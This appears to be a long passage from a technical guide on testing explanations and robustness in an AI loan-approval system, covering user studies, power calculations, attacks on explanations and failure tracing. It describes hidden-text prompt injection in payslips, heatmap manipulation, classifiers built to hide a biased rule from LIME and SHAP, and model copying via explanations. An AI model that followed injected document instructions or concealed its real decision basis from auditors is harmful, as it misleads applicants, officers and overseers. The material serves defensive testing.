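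This test checks whether applicants can act on the explanation. They receive a refusal letter and do whatever they think is right, such as disputing a figure, sending a better document or accepting the decision. The tester puts a misread figure in half of the letters. The control group gets refusal letters without the figures. The tester measures the share of applicants with a wrong figure who dispute it, and the share with correct figures who dispute one.

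Before the test, the tester has to decide which action each piece of information should lead to. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) offers a starting point, a catalogue based on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers. It links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, including phoning a colleague and trusting the system more. The participants described what they would do with a mock-up. The usual flaw of this design is that it stops at what people say they would do, and saying "I would complain" takes less effort than finding the right form.

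The lender requires that at least 80% of refused applicants can identify a wrong figure and name a change that would have avoided the refusal. In a study of 100 applicants, 80 successes would not be enough to show that the letter meets this requirement, because a letter that only 75% of applicants can use could also reach 80 by luck. For 95% confidence, at least 87 must succeed. A letter that 90% of applicants can use would pass this test about 88% of the time, but at 85% it would pass only about 35% of the time. The lender therefore needs either a letter that clearly exceeds the requirement or a larger study.

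### Trust, satisfaction and correct reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do with a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate if people can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. An officer who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its errors.

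In this invented example, the assistant gives the correct recommendation for 80 of 100 applications.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations that officers accept (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers reject (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

The explanation leaves overall accuracy unchanged, but officers catch 40% of the errors instead of 60%. They might still report that they trust the system more and find it more helpful. In both columns they do no better than the assistant alone, which a study without an AI-only comparison would not show. The additional missed errors also matter for robustness, since the officers are the last check on altered payslips.

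Satisfaction questionnaires are somewhat useful because people may ignore explanations they dislike. The questionnaires can't replace counting how often people accept or reject the AI's advice, but a study can easily include both. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, separately measures how often participants use the AI's predictions and how much they trust the AI.

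### What experiments with people have found

Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations mainly where the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but they would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 87% of the time on its own.

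They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% with the confidence score and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations gave no significant gain on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions but more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's errors there by themselves.

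The participants' opinions were a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations prepared by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. On the law questions, the shares were 63% and 45%. Accuracy didn't improve significantly on either task.

For a tester, the weak point of this experiment is how few errors the AI made. An AI that is 84% accurate on 50 reviews makes eight mistakes, and one that is 65% accurate on 20 questions makes seven. The findings about wrong advice therefore depend on only 23 items, however many people judged them. The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, while a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

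*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments. It expresses each result as *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. It mattered more whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

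A follow-up from October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to contradict the earlier result on explanations. It used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

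Both findings can be true. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow the AI will raise their accuracy, even if they can't recognise its errors. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of the studies can't show whether this happened. The paper also describes the comparison as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it bears more on the lender's assistant than on its scoring model.

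*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides more direct evidence in favour of explanations and reports results for right and wrong advice separately. In this experiment, explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% interval 0% to 33%). In the two comparisons that varied only the explanation, the gains were 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. The experiment found no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. It could have missed a drop, though it did detect one when it broke the advice down into parts.

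Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis review, seven report that measures such as explanations improved appropriate reliance, five report harm and six report no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. The lender can't infer from these results how its own officers will respond, but it can copy the better study designs, which include a control group shown only the system's confidence and separate counts for right and wrong advice.

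### Doctors who wanted to check the prediction

A tester can also test the wrong explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected the clinicians to want the model's internals explained, but the clinicians couldn't say what they needed when the developers asked them.

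The team then tried the system with three clinicians on nine infants. For the first two infants, it showed the clinicians only the prediction. The system gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The team also saw the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second passage. From the third infant on, the team therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that the clinicians could replay the suspicious passages and judge for themselves.

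For the eighth infant, the system predicted a risk of 76%, but the clinicians judged the risk low. Because of the graph, one of them watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues call the resulting needs *evaluative requirements*, meaning that the system must let users compare its output with their own assessment. For the loan officer, the equivalent would be a link from each extracted figure to its place on the payslip. These links would help the officer catch misread documents, which a ranking of the factors behind the score can't reveal.

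The case is good evidence of what these clinicians wanted, but it can't show that the graph improved diagnoses. It had three users and no control group, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues tested a related idea, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The lender should therefore test the link as it would any other explanation.

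### How many loan officers the study needs

Suppose officers catch 60% of the assistant's wrong recommendations without explanations, and the lender wants to know whether explanations raise this to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and wants 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of judgements in each group is then roughly

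> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.75 · 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket is the variance of single judgements, and 0.15 is the improvement. If each officer makes one judgement, the study needs about 150 officers per group, or 300 in all. Detecting an improvement half as large, to 67.5%, would take about 640 officers per group.

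Few lenders can spare 300 officers, so each officer will have to judge several cases. But ten judgements by one officer contain less information than one judgement from each of ten officers, because careful officers catch many more errors than hurried ones. With *m* judgements per officer and a correlation of ρ between judgements by the same officer, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

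With ten judgements per officer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs 420 judgements from 42 officers. With 20 judgements per officer, each group needs 36 officers, and no number of judgements per officer brings this below 30. If there is no real difference between the groups, a tester who treats each officer's ten judgements as independent would still report one about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

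The study needs even fewer officers if each one works both with and without explanations. Each officer then serves as their own comparison, and 24 officers in total are enough if each judges five wrong recommendations with an explanation and five without. This assumes that explanations help all officers about equally, and that officers don't learn from the explanations what to look for in the other cases. Having half of the officers start without explanations reduces the effect of this learning but doesn't remove it.

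All these numbers include only wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in five is wrong, an officer has to judge 50 applications to see ten errors. The errors should also differ between officers, or the result will apply only to the ten errors the tester chose.

### Testing in stages

At five minutes per application, the study with two groups would take its 84 officers 350 hours in total, and the version with 24 officers would take 100 hours. A supplier that updates its language model every month can reasonably object that it can't repeat such a study for every release.

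The objection is weaker for the letters. Bansal and colleagues paid participants an average of $3.35 for judging reviews, so 100 people would cost about $335 at that rate. Members of the public are poor substitutes for loan officers, but they can stand in fairly well for applicants, who have more at stake.

One reply is to save people's time for explanations that have passed cheaper tests. Lago and colleagues propose a fixed order:

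1. *Consistency*: similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. *Plausibility*: the explanation agrees with what experts consider relevant.
3. *Fidelity*: it reflects what the model actually did.
4. *Usefulness*: people do the task better or faster with it than without it.

Their argument is partly about cost, because the first three tests can use stored data and only the fourth needs people at work. They also argue that an explanation that changes with every trivial change in the input is hard to rely on, one that makes no sense to experts won't help them, and one that makes sense but is false will mislead them. The framework sets no thresholds, so these have to be justified for each application. Lago and colleagues demonstrate only the first three stages, on breast X-rays, so it is still unknown whether passing the early tests predicts usefulness.

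Testing plausibility before fidelity can hide flaws in the model. If a classifier relies on patient information in the background of an image, as in an example from Lago and colleagues, a strict plausibility filter would discard the true explanation before anybody learned that the classifier was flawed. It seems better to test fidelity first and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model. Changing the order adds little work because neither test needs a new user study.

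Another option is to use simulated users. A language model reads each refusal letter and answers the questions that applicants would get, such as which income the system used and what change would have avoided the refusal. It can read thousands of letters overnight, so it would quickly show if a new release leaves out a figure. But it may understand a letter that confuses applicants, because it probably knows what NMI means and doesn't skim the letter or panic at the word "refused".

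A simulated user stands in for real people, so the tester has to compare its results with theirs first. Overall agreement is a poor measure for this comparison. Suppose people understand 80 of 100 letters, and the simulated user understands the same 80 and fails on only two of the other 20. It agrees with people on 82% of the letters but misses 90% of the ones people don't understand. Simulating officers is even harder, because the simulation would have to accept wrong advice as often as real officers do, and for the same reasons.

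The lender can still use simulated readers to flag possible problems in every release, as long as it doesn't count their answers towards the 80%. It should repeat the study with officers when the explanations change in form or content, or when the assistant starts to make different errors. Officers who have learned to double-check incomes may not notice when a new version misreads loan repayments instead, even if the explanations look the same.

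## Attacking the explanations themselves

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to corrupt the explanations. Suppose the lender's forgery detector shows officers a heatmap of the areas that made a payslip look forged. A forger who can't get her payslip classified as genuine may still be able to move the heatmap from the edited income to the company logo. The officer examines the logo, finds nothing wrong and overrules the warning, so the lender approves a forged application even though the detector flagged the payslip.

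*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction from attacks that change the prediction but keep the explanation similar. In an attack of the second kind, hidden text might raise an applicant's income to €2,650 while the summary on the officer's screen looks normal. A provider can also be the attacker, by building a system whose explanations conceal what it relies on.

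### Small changes to a picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks on explanations. They took 512 pictures that an image classifier labelled correctly and looked for changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel that would alter the explanation but not the label. The search resembles PGD, except that each step increases the difference between the old and new explanations:

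> maximise *D*(*I*(*x*), *I*(*x* + δ)), with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted label

Here *I* gives each pixel an importance score, δ is the change to the picture, and *D* measures how much the two explanations differ. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moved the centre of the heatmap as far as possible. A third moved the heatmap to a region the attackers chose, such as a cloud above a truck, while the classifier still recognised the truck.

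The attacks worked on all three explanation methods in the main experiment. But random changes of the same size also disrupted the explanations, leaving on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. A tester who reports only the attack may therefore blame it for instability that random noise also causes.

Explanations that point to training examples were vulnerable too. For each of 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, Ghorbani and colleagues calculated which training pictures had most influenced the classifier's prediction. On average, only two of the top five were still in the top five after an attack. In one case, the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a sunflower increased, while the most influential training pictures changed from sunflowers to roses.

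Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the explanation methods still worked correctly, because the network did react differently to the two pictures. Both heatmaps could therefore pass a fidelity test, so the tester has to compare them to notice the attack.

Their analysis also suggests which models are most exposed. If the explanation is the gradient of a score *S*, a small change δ alters it by about *H*δ, where *H* contains the second derivatives of *S*. In a linear model *H* is zero, so the gradient is the same for every input and this attack can't work. The simplest vulnerable model is *S* = *g*(*w* · *x*), which applies a curved function *g* to a weighted sum. If the attacker changes every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each importance score changes by the fraction

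> ε · (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|) · *g*″(*w* · *x*) / *g*′(*w* · *x*)

With *n* weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, the sum in brackets is √*n*, or about 4.5 for a scoring model with 20 features and 224 for a picture with 50,000 pixels. In this simple model every score changes by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same. It can change only in a more complex network. Still, the calculation fits the finding that the attacks worked less well on small pictures than on large ones.

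In more complex networks, the changes that most affect the explanation differ from those that most affect the label. Passing a robustness test of the label is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is robust. Keeping the network's parameters secret may not protect explanations much, because *eXIAA* (2025) describes a black-box attack on explanations that works with any type of model.

Ghorbani and colleagues fed their images directly into the networks and involved no users in their tests. Their results therefore don't show whether the forger's altered heatmap would survive compression on the upload page or mislead an officer.

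### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

The altered copies of an application that LIME and SHAP run through the model often look unlike real applications, which a dishonest provider can exploit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that apply one rule to real data and another to everything else:

> *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

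The system combines a biased rule, *f*, with a harmless one, ψ. A third model, trained on real records and altered copies, classifies each input and applies *f* to those it classifies as real and ψ to the rest. LIME and SHAP query the system mostly with altered records, so they mostly measure ψ, while real people get the decisions of *f*.

The experiment used records of 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. For the loans, the harmless rule used the size of the payments relative to income. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the explanation method no longer ranks race or gender as the most important feature.

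| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Decisions that still matched the biased rule, in the version built against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The loan test set had only 100 applicants, so the 91% and 85% figures each have a margin of error of six to seven points. The third model, built to deceive SHAP, misclassified some real applicants as altered copies and applied the harmless rule to them, which changed a fifth of the loan decisions. In the versions built to deceive LIME, every decision matched the biased rule.

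Classifiers built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP, so testers have some reason to use both. A test with realistic applications is harder to evade. The tester takes real applications, changes only the applicant's title and first name in every document, and submits both versions through the upload page. Both versions look real, so the biased rule should decide most of them and produce different results for each pair. Just counting approvals by gender would also expose these classifiers, because a rule based only on gender approves everyone of one gender and nobody of the other. A provider that gave gender only a small weight would be harder to catch.

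Slack and colleagues built these classifiers themselves, so the experiment shows that the deception is possible but not that any provider has used it in a deployed system.

### Testing the decision and the explanation together

In a joint test, the tester submits a clean and an attacked copy of each application. The tester then records whether the system makes the same decision on both copies and whether its explanation gives the true reason for its decision on the attacked copy.

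According to *Unifying VXAI*, evaluations usually measure how far the attacked result is from the original or from the attacker's target. Distance is a poor criterion for the lender's letters, because a letter with one wrong digit in the income is almost identical to the correct one but still false.

Suppose the lender tests 500 applications that the policy rules refuse on the true documents. In some, the applicant has hidden text in a payslip. In others, a hostile acquaintance has written instructions in a payment reference. If the rules still refuse the attacked copy, the explanation is the letter to the applicant. If they let it through, the explanation is what the officer sees on screen: the extracted figures, where they came from and the summary. The lender uses only applications whose clean copy gets a true explanation, so that it doesn't blame the attack for existing errors. These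 results are invented:

| | Explanation true | Explanation false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules still refuse | 380 | 45 | 425 |
| Rules let the application through | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The 25 applications that got through with a false explanation matter most to the officer. For the other 50, the screen shows that the €2,650 income came from text that isn't visible on the page, so the officer has a reason to investigate. For the 25 with a false explanation, the screen presents €2,650 as the figure printed on the payslip. If officers approve one of the 50 and six of the 25, the approval rate is 2% with a true explanation and 24% with a false one.

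The 45 refusals with a false explanation matter most to applicants. For example, a refusal letter may cite an applicant's short time in her job when the real reason was that her repayments were too high. She may wait a year, apply again and be refused because her repayments are still too high. All 45 refusals would pass a test of robustness alone because the decisions did not change.

Separate tests would find 75 changed decisions and 70 false explanations. As with the miss rates of the lender's two filters, these totals aren't enough to work out how many applications had both failures. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 70, and would be about 10 if the failures were independent. The lender therefore needs to record both results for each application. It also needs to set a limit for each kind of failure before the test.

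A third copy with a harmless change, such as a new scan of the same payslip, serves the same purpose as the random noise in the picture experiment. If the system's explanation for this copy is also false, it can give false explanations even when nobody is attacking it.

### Do explanations help attackers copy a model?

A letter that explains a decision to an applicant can also help an attacker. For example, detailed explanations may make a model easier to copy, and the attacker can then practise attacks on the copy.

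One explanation can be enough to copy a linear model. Suppose the model compares a weighted sum of two features with a threshold, and each refusal comes with a counterfactual, the nearest point that would pass. The shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so it has the same direction as the weights. An applicant at (2, 1) who learns that (3, 3) would pass can infer weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Since (3, 3) lies on the boundary, the rule is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≥ 9. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports this result for linear classifiers with suitable distance measures. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows that an attacker can also use optimal counterfactuals to copy decision trees and combinations of trees efficiently.

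The lender's letters reveal the 40% rule in a similar way, but the threat model already allows for that. Exact counterfactuals for the scoring model would be riskier, because its parameters are supposed to stay secret.

In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. But Oksuz et al. warn that many studies change the attack method as well as the explanation. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers have to compare the same attack with and without it.

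*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that copies a model by altering the features that a LIME or SHAP explanation ranks highest. Across six tabular datasets and five types of model, altering randomly chosen features worked about as well. On average, copies made with random features agreed with the original model 0.16 percentage points more often than copies made with SHAP's ranking and 0.64 points more often than copies made with LIME's, both within the margin of error.

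LIME also reveals the values at which it divides a feature into ranges, such as income bands. Knowing these values improved the copy by up to 41 points. By default, though, they are quartiles of the background data, and attackers could calculate similarly useful ones from a few records of their own. The service's values had a clear advantage only when the attacker had no examples of most categories, and it averaged 5.4 points. Magara and colleagues also built an attack that uses no explanations, which beat the original attack by 3.8 points on average. Their attacker knows the type of model and sees its probabilities, whereas the lender's applicants see only a decision and a letter.

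How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what it contains. Gradients and exact counterfactuals can reveal a lot about a model, while a ranking of features may add little to what the attacker can already find out.

Explanations can also help attackers evade a model without copying it. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses them to build attacks on programs that classify the sentiment of a text. The lender could measure this effect by comparing two equally skilled attack teams with the same budget. One team would get the real refusal letters and the other only the refusals. The lender would then count how many of each team's campaigns get past the policy rules.

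These copying and evasion experiments target models, and none tests a complete lending system with its submission limits and officers. For a related privacy risk, however, there is evidence from commercial services. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM that reconstructed people's private data from their Shapley explanations. The attacker first used their own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then needed a copy of the victim's explanation report. A lender that stores such reports should protect them as carefully as the payslips.

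### Does training for robustness improve explanations?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, may also change the network's explanations. Etmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that more robust networks generally have heatmaps that are easier to interpret. Later work has found that these heatmaps concentrate on fewer pixels.

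A linear model shows why adversarial training can make saliency maps sparse. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can change the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this attacker penalises large sums, which tends to push unimportant weights to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer networks. The proof covers a close relative of adversarial training, in the limit of many neurons, much data and very small attacks.

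But a more concentrated heatmap isn't necessarily more stable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared three ways of training image classifiers. The table gives their results for plain-gradient heatmaps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Instability here means how much the explanation changes relative to the model's output.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concentration of the heatmap | Instability |
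|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| Adversarial, with smoothing inside the network | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |

Adversarial training increased instability on all three datasets and for both explanation methods. Smoothing reduced it in every case, but never to the level seen with ordinary training. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. A robust model's output changes less, so the ratio can rise even if the explanation changes no more. When the input contained random noise, the heatmaps of adversarially trained networks were more stable.

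Participants in a 65-person study rated the smoothed heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy. These opinions don't show that the heatmaps help anyone catch a wrong result.

Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that outside image classification, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), robust models that predict students' performance relied on fewer important features, and their explanations varied less between training runs. These results aren't enough to predict how adversarial training would affect explanations of the lender's scoring model.

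Researchers have also tried to train for both properties at once. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds a goal for the explanation to adversarial training, because an explanation can stay stable under attack while the model relies on the wrong features. The evidence on all these training methods comes from models tested on their own. If the lender retrains its forgery detector to resist attacks, it has to repeat the fidelity tests and check whether officers can still use the new heatmaps to find the edited digits.

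## Tracing failures, retesting and reporting

The lender's loan system failed its robustness test because the attack team got four of the 299 applications approved. The lender can't tell from this result what to repair. It could retrain the document reader, add a filter, change a rule or give its officers more time, but some of these repairs might not have prevented any of the four approvals.

### Replacing one output at a time

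To trace a failure, the tester reruns the failed case, changing only one component's output to the correct value. If the failure disappears, repairing that component would have prevented it. The tester knows the correct values because the attack team started from documents with known figures.

In one of the four cases, hidden text made the language model report an income of €2,650 instead of €2,400. When the tester gives the policy rule the correct figure, the rule rejects the application. The tester then restores the €2,650 and adds a warning to the officer's screen that the figure comes from invisible text. If officers now reject the application, the lender could have stopped the attack there too. The method finds every place where a repair would work, so the lender can choose the cheapest.

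Making one replacement at a time can miss faults that occur together. Suppose the program for the 40% rule also has the earlier fault of reading only the first existing loan, so it counts repayments of €460 a month instead of €1,060.

| Income used | Repayments counted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,650 (false) | €460 (false) | €1,060 | Passes |
| €2,400 (corrected) | €460 (false) | €960 | Passes |
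| €2,650 (false) | €1,060 (corrected) | €1,060 | Passes |
| €2,400 (corrected) | €1,060 (corrected) | €960 | Refused |

When two components each produce a wrong value and either value is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one leaves the failure in place. A tester who stopped after trying each correction separately would wrongly conclude that neither component was at fault. If no single replacement removes a failure, the tester has to try replacing components in pairs, and a system with five components has ten pairs.

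The corrected value must also reach every later component. If the rule receives €2,400 but the officer's summary still shows €2,650, the replay tests a situation that would never occur.

A failure may also disappear by chance. If the unchanged attack succeeds half the time, one refusal after a replacement is weak evidence that the replacement stopped the attack. Five refusals in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but each test requires an officer who hasn't seen the case before.

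### Logs and statistical blame

Replaying every failure this way is slow, but logs can narrow the search. The lender already keeps records to check its explanations. To trace failures, it also needs to record the extracted text, the filters' results and what the officer saw. The tester then looks for the first difference between the logs of the attacked and clean copies. That difference may be harmless, such as a misspelt employer name, so the tester still has to confirm by replacement that it caused the failure.

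Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, automate the comparison of logs for systems with several neural networks. Their program runs each input unchanged and again with an alteration such as fog, and records which networks ran and what each produced. Every network has to satisfy certain metamorphic relations, such as giving a sign the same label in both runs, so nobody has to supply the correct label. Each network then gets a failure score:

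> failure score = failed runs in which this network broke a relation / all failed runs

Dividing a network's score by the sum of all the scores gives its share of the blame.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tried this on the vision system of a self-driving railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and passes some of them to one of five classifiers, for example to read the speed limit on a sign. The researchers added simulated weather, blur and noise to pictures taken from the front of trains. Only two of the five classifiers ever ran. The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations in the published results, which suggests improving it first. For fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the signal classifier.

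The scores are hard to interpret. The shares of blame for one alteration should add up to 1, but the published scores add up to 0.25 for one kind of noise and 1.05 for changed brightness. The relations are also easy for the detector to satisfy. What it finds in the altered picture must be a subset of what it found in the original, so a detector that misses every sign in fog passes. When a test fails and a classifier did not run because the detector missed a sign, the published algorithm still adds to the classifier's blame score.

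SETA also counts a run as failed if any network breaks a relation, regardless of what the vehicle does next. By this definition, the loan system would fail each time the language model misread an income, even if an officer noticed the mistake. A tester could adapt the method by counting a run as failed only if the final decision is wrong.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. Suppose the lender has 100 failed runs. The document reader deviates in 90 of them, and the scoring model deviates in 60 because it received a false income. The method would assign the scoring model 40% of the blame even though it worked correctly. Replacing the false income with the true one would reveal the mistake, because the model's score would return to normal. Chowdhury and D'Souza leave such interventions to future work. Their experiments also used no attacks optimised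 to fool the networks, so it is unknown how well the method traces such attacks.

### Testing a repair

Suppose the lender adds a filter that rejects documents with white text on a white background. The tester first repeats each old attack several times to check that the repair works at all. If the filter had no effect, an attack that used to succeed in 30% of attempts would fail nine times in a row only about 4% of the time, so nine straight failures are reasonable evidence that something has changed.

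The old attacks can't show whether the filter stops an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might use pale grey text, shrink the letters to the size of a dot, or put the text behind a logo. The attack team needs a description of the filter and time to design an adaptive attack. Without this step, the lender may be left with a filter that recognises only the four payslips used in the old attacks.

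The formal test also needs a new random sample of 299 applications, since the lender has already studied the old ones. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a faulty system will pass by chance. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing each test. If the lender makes five useless repairs and tests again after each, the chance of at least one pass is about 22%. Anyone judging the final result therefore has to know about the earlier failures.

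A robustness repair can also make explanations false. The new filter can refuse an application, but the program that writes the letters uses only the policy rules, the score and the officer's decision. A letter may therefore give an applicant's short time in her job as the reason for refusal when the real reason was an invisible layer of text in a scanned payslip. After the repair, the tester has to compare letters with logs again, replay the stated changes again, and count how many honest applications still reach an officer.

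### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. The table lists changes that can invalidate the result and the tests to repeat first.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier updates the language model | Old and adaptive attacks; replay of the letters |
| Prompt | The lender tells the model to ignore instructions in documents | Hidden-text attacks; honest documents that contain instructions, such as payment terms |
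| Filter | The lender relaxes a filter after complaints from customers | Attacks that the filter used to stop |
| Tool | The officers' assistant can now edit customer records | Attacks through every channel that the assistant reads |
| Data source | A direct feed from the bank replaces uploaded statements | Attacks through the new feed; accuracy of the extracted figures |
| Interface | The officer's screen no longer shows the payslip next to the figures | Attacks up to the final decision; error detection by officers |
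| Staff procedure | Officers get three minutes per application instead of five | The same tests with officers |

The last two changes are the easiest to miss because they don't affect any model. Every component test would give the same result, even though officers might catch far fewer false incomes. The gentler braking in the stop-sign experiments was a change of this kind.

The lender can't repeat a 299-campaign test every time someone adds a sentence to a prompt. It can rerun a fixed set of old attacks after small changes, and the full test after larger changes or an unexpected result. It should also repeat the full test at set intervals, even if nothing in the system changes, because attackers learn new methods.

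### Models that change without notice

The lender can retest after a change only if it knows about the change. Its software supplier may rent the language model from another company, which can replace the model without changing its name.

The lender can detect a change to the model by sending it the same 200 documents every day, half of them containing old attacks, and comparing the extracted figures with a reference set. Some results will differ by chance. If about 2% normally do, the lender can expect four differences a day and ten or more on fewer than 1% of days, so an alarm set at ten would be false about three times a year. The check will miss a change that affects only new kinds of attack, so the lender also needs a contract that either fixes the model version or requires the provider to give notice and time to test the replacement.

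A provider can also cut off access to a model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of AI systems work together, describes how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. It would be safer for a lender to test a substitute in advance, or to have officers read the documents themselves until the tests are finished, than to switch to another model the same day and test it later.

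Research on audits may have paid too little attention to this dependence. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 papers and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on external components and supply chains.

### What audits of whole systems have covered

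Few established methods exist for auditing a whole AI system. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that go beyond the model to cover connections between a system's components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several AI systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 propose an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. The search ended in November 2024, so the review leaves out most of the recent work on agents.

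In aerospace, by contrast, independent auditors conduct such audits to a standard and use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. Most of the AI audits in the review lack an external auditor, often because only insiders can access the necessary data and parameters. Some also present a model's results as the system's. For example, Davis and colleagues describe an audit of "systems" that classify skin cancer, but the audit measured only the models.

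They also cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. The figures come from *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which Davis and Moon co-wrote. The researchers collected 791 measures from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and found that 453 target the model. Many measures target more than one part of a system, so the others don't necessarily ignore the model.

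The 3% is consistent with the breakdown by type of harm. Of the 205 measures concerning harm to society at large, 10.7% (about 22) assess the full system, which is 2.8% of the 791 measures. But 15 full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy use, which leaves about seven for everything else.
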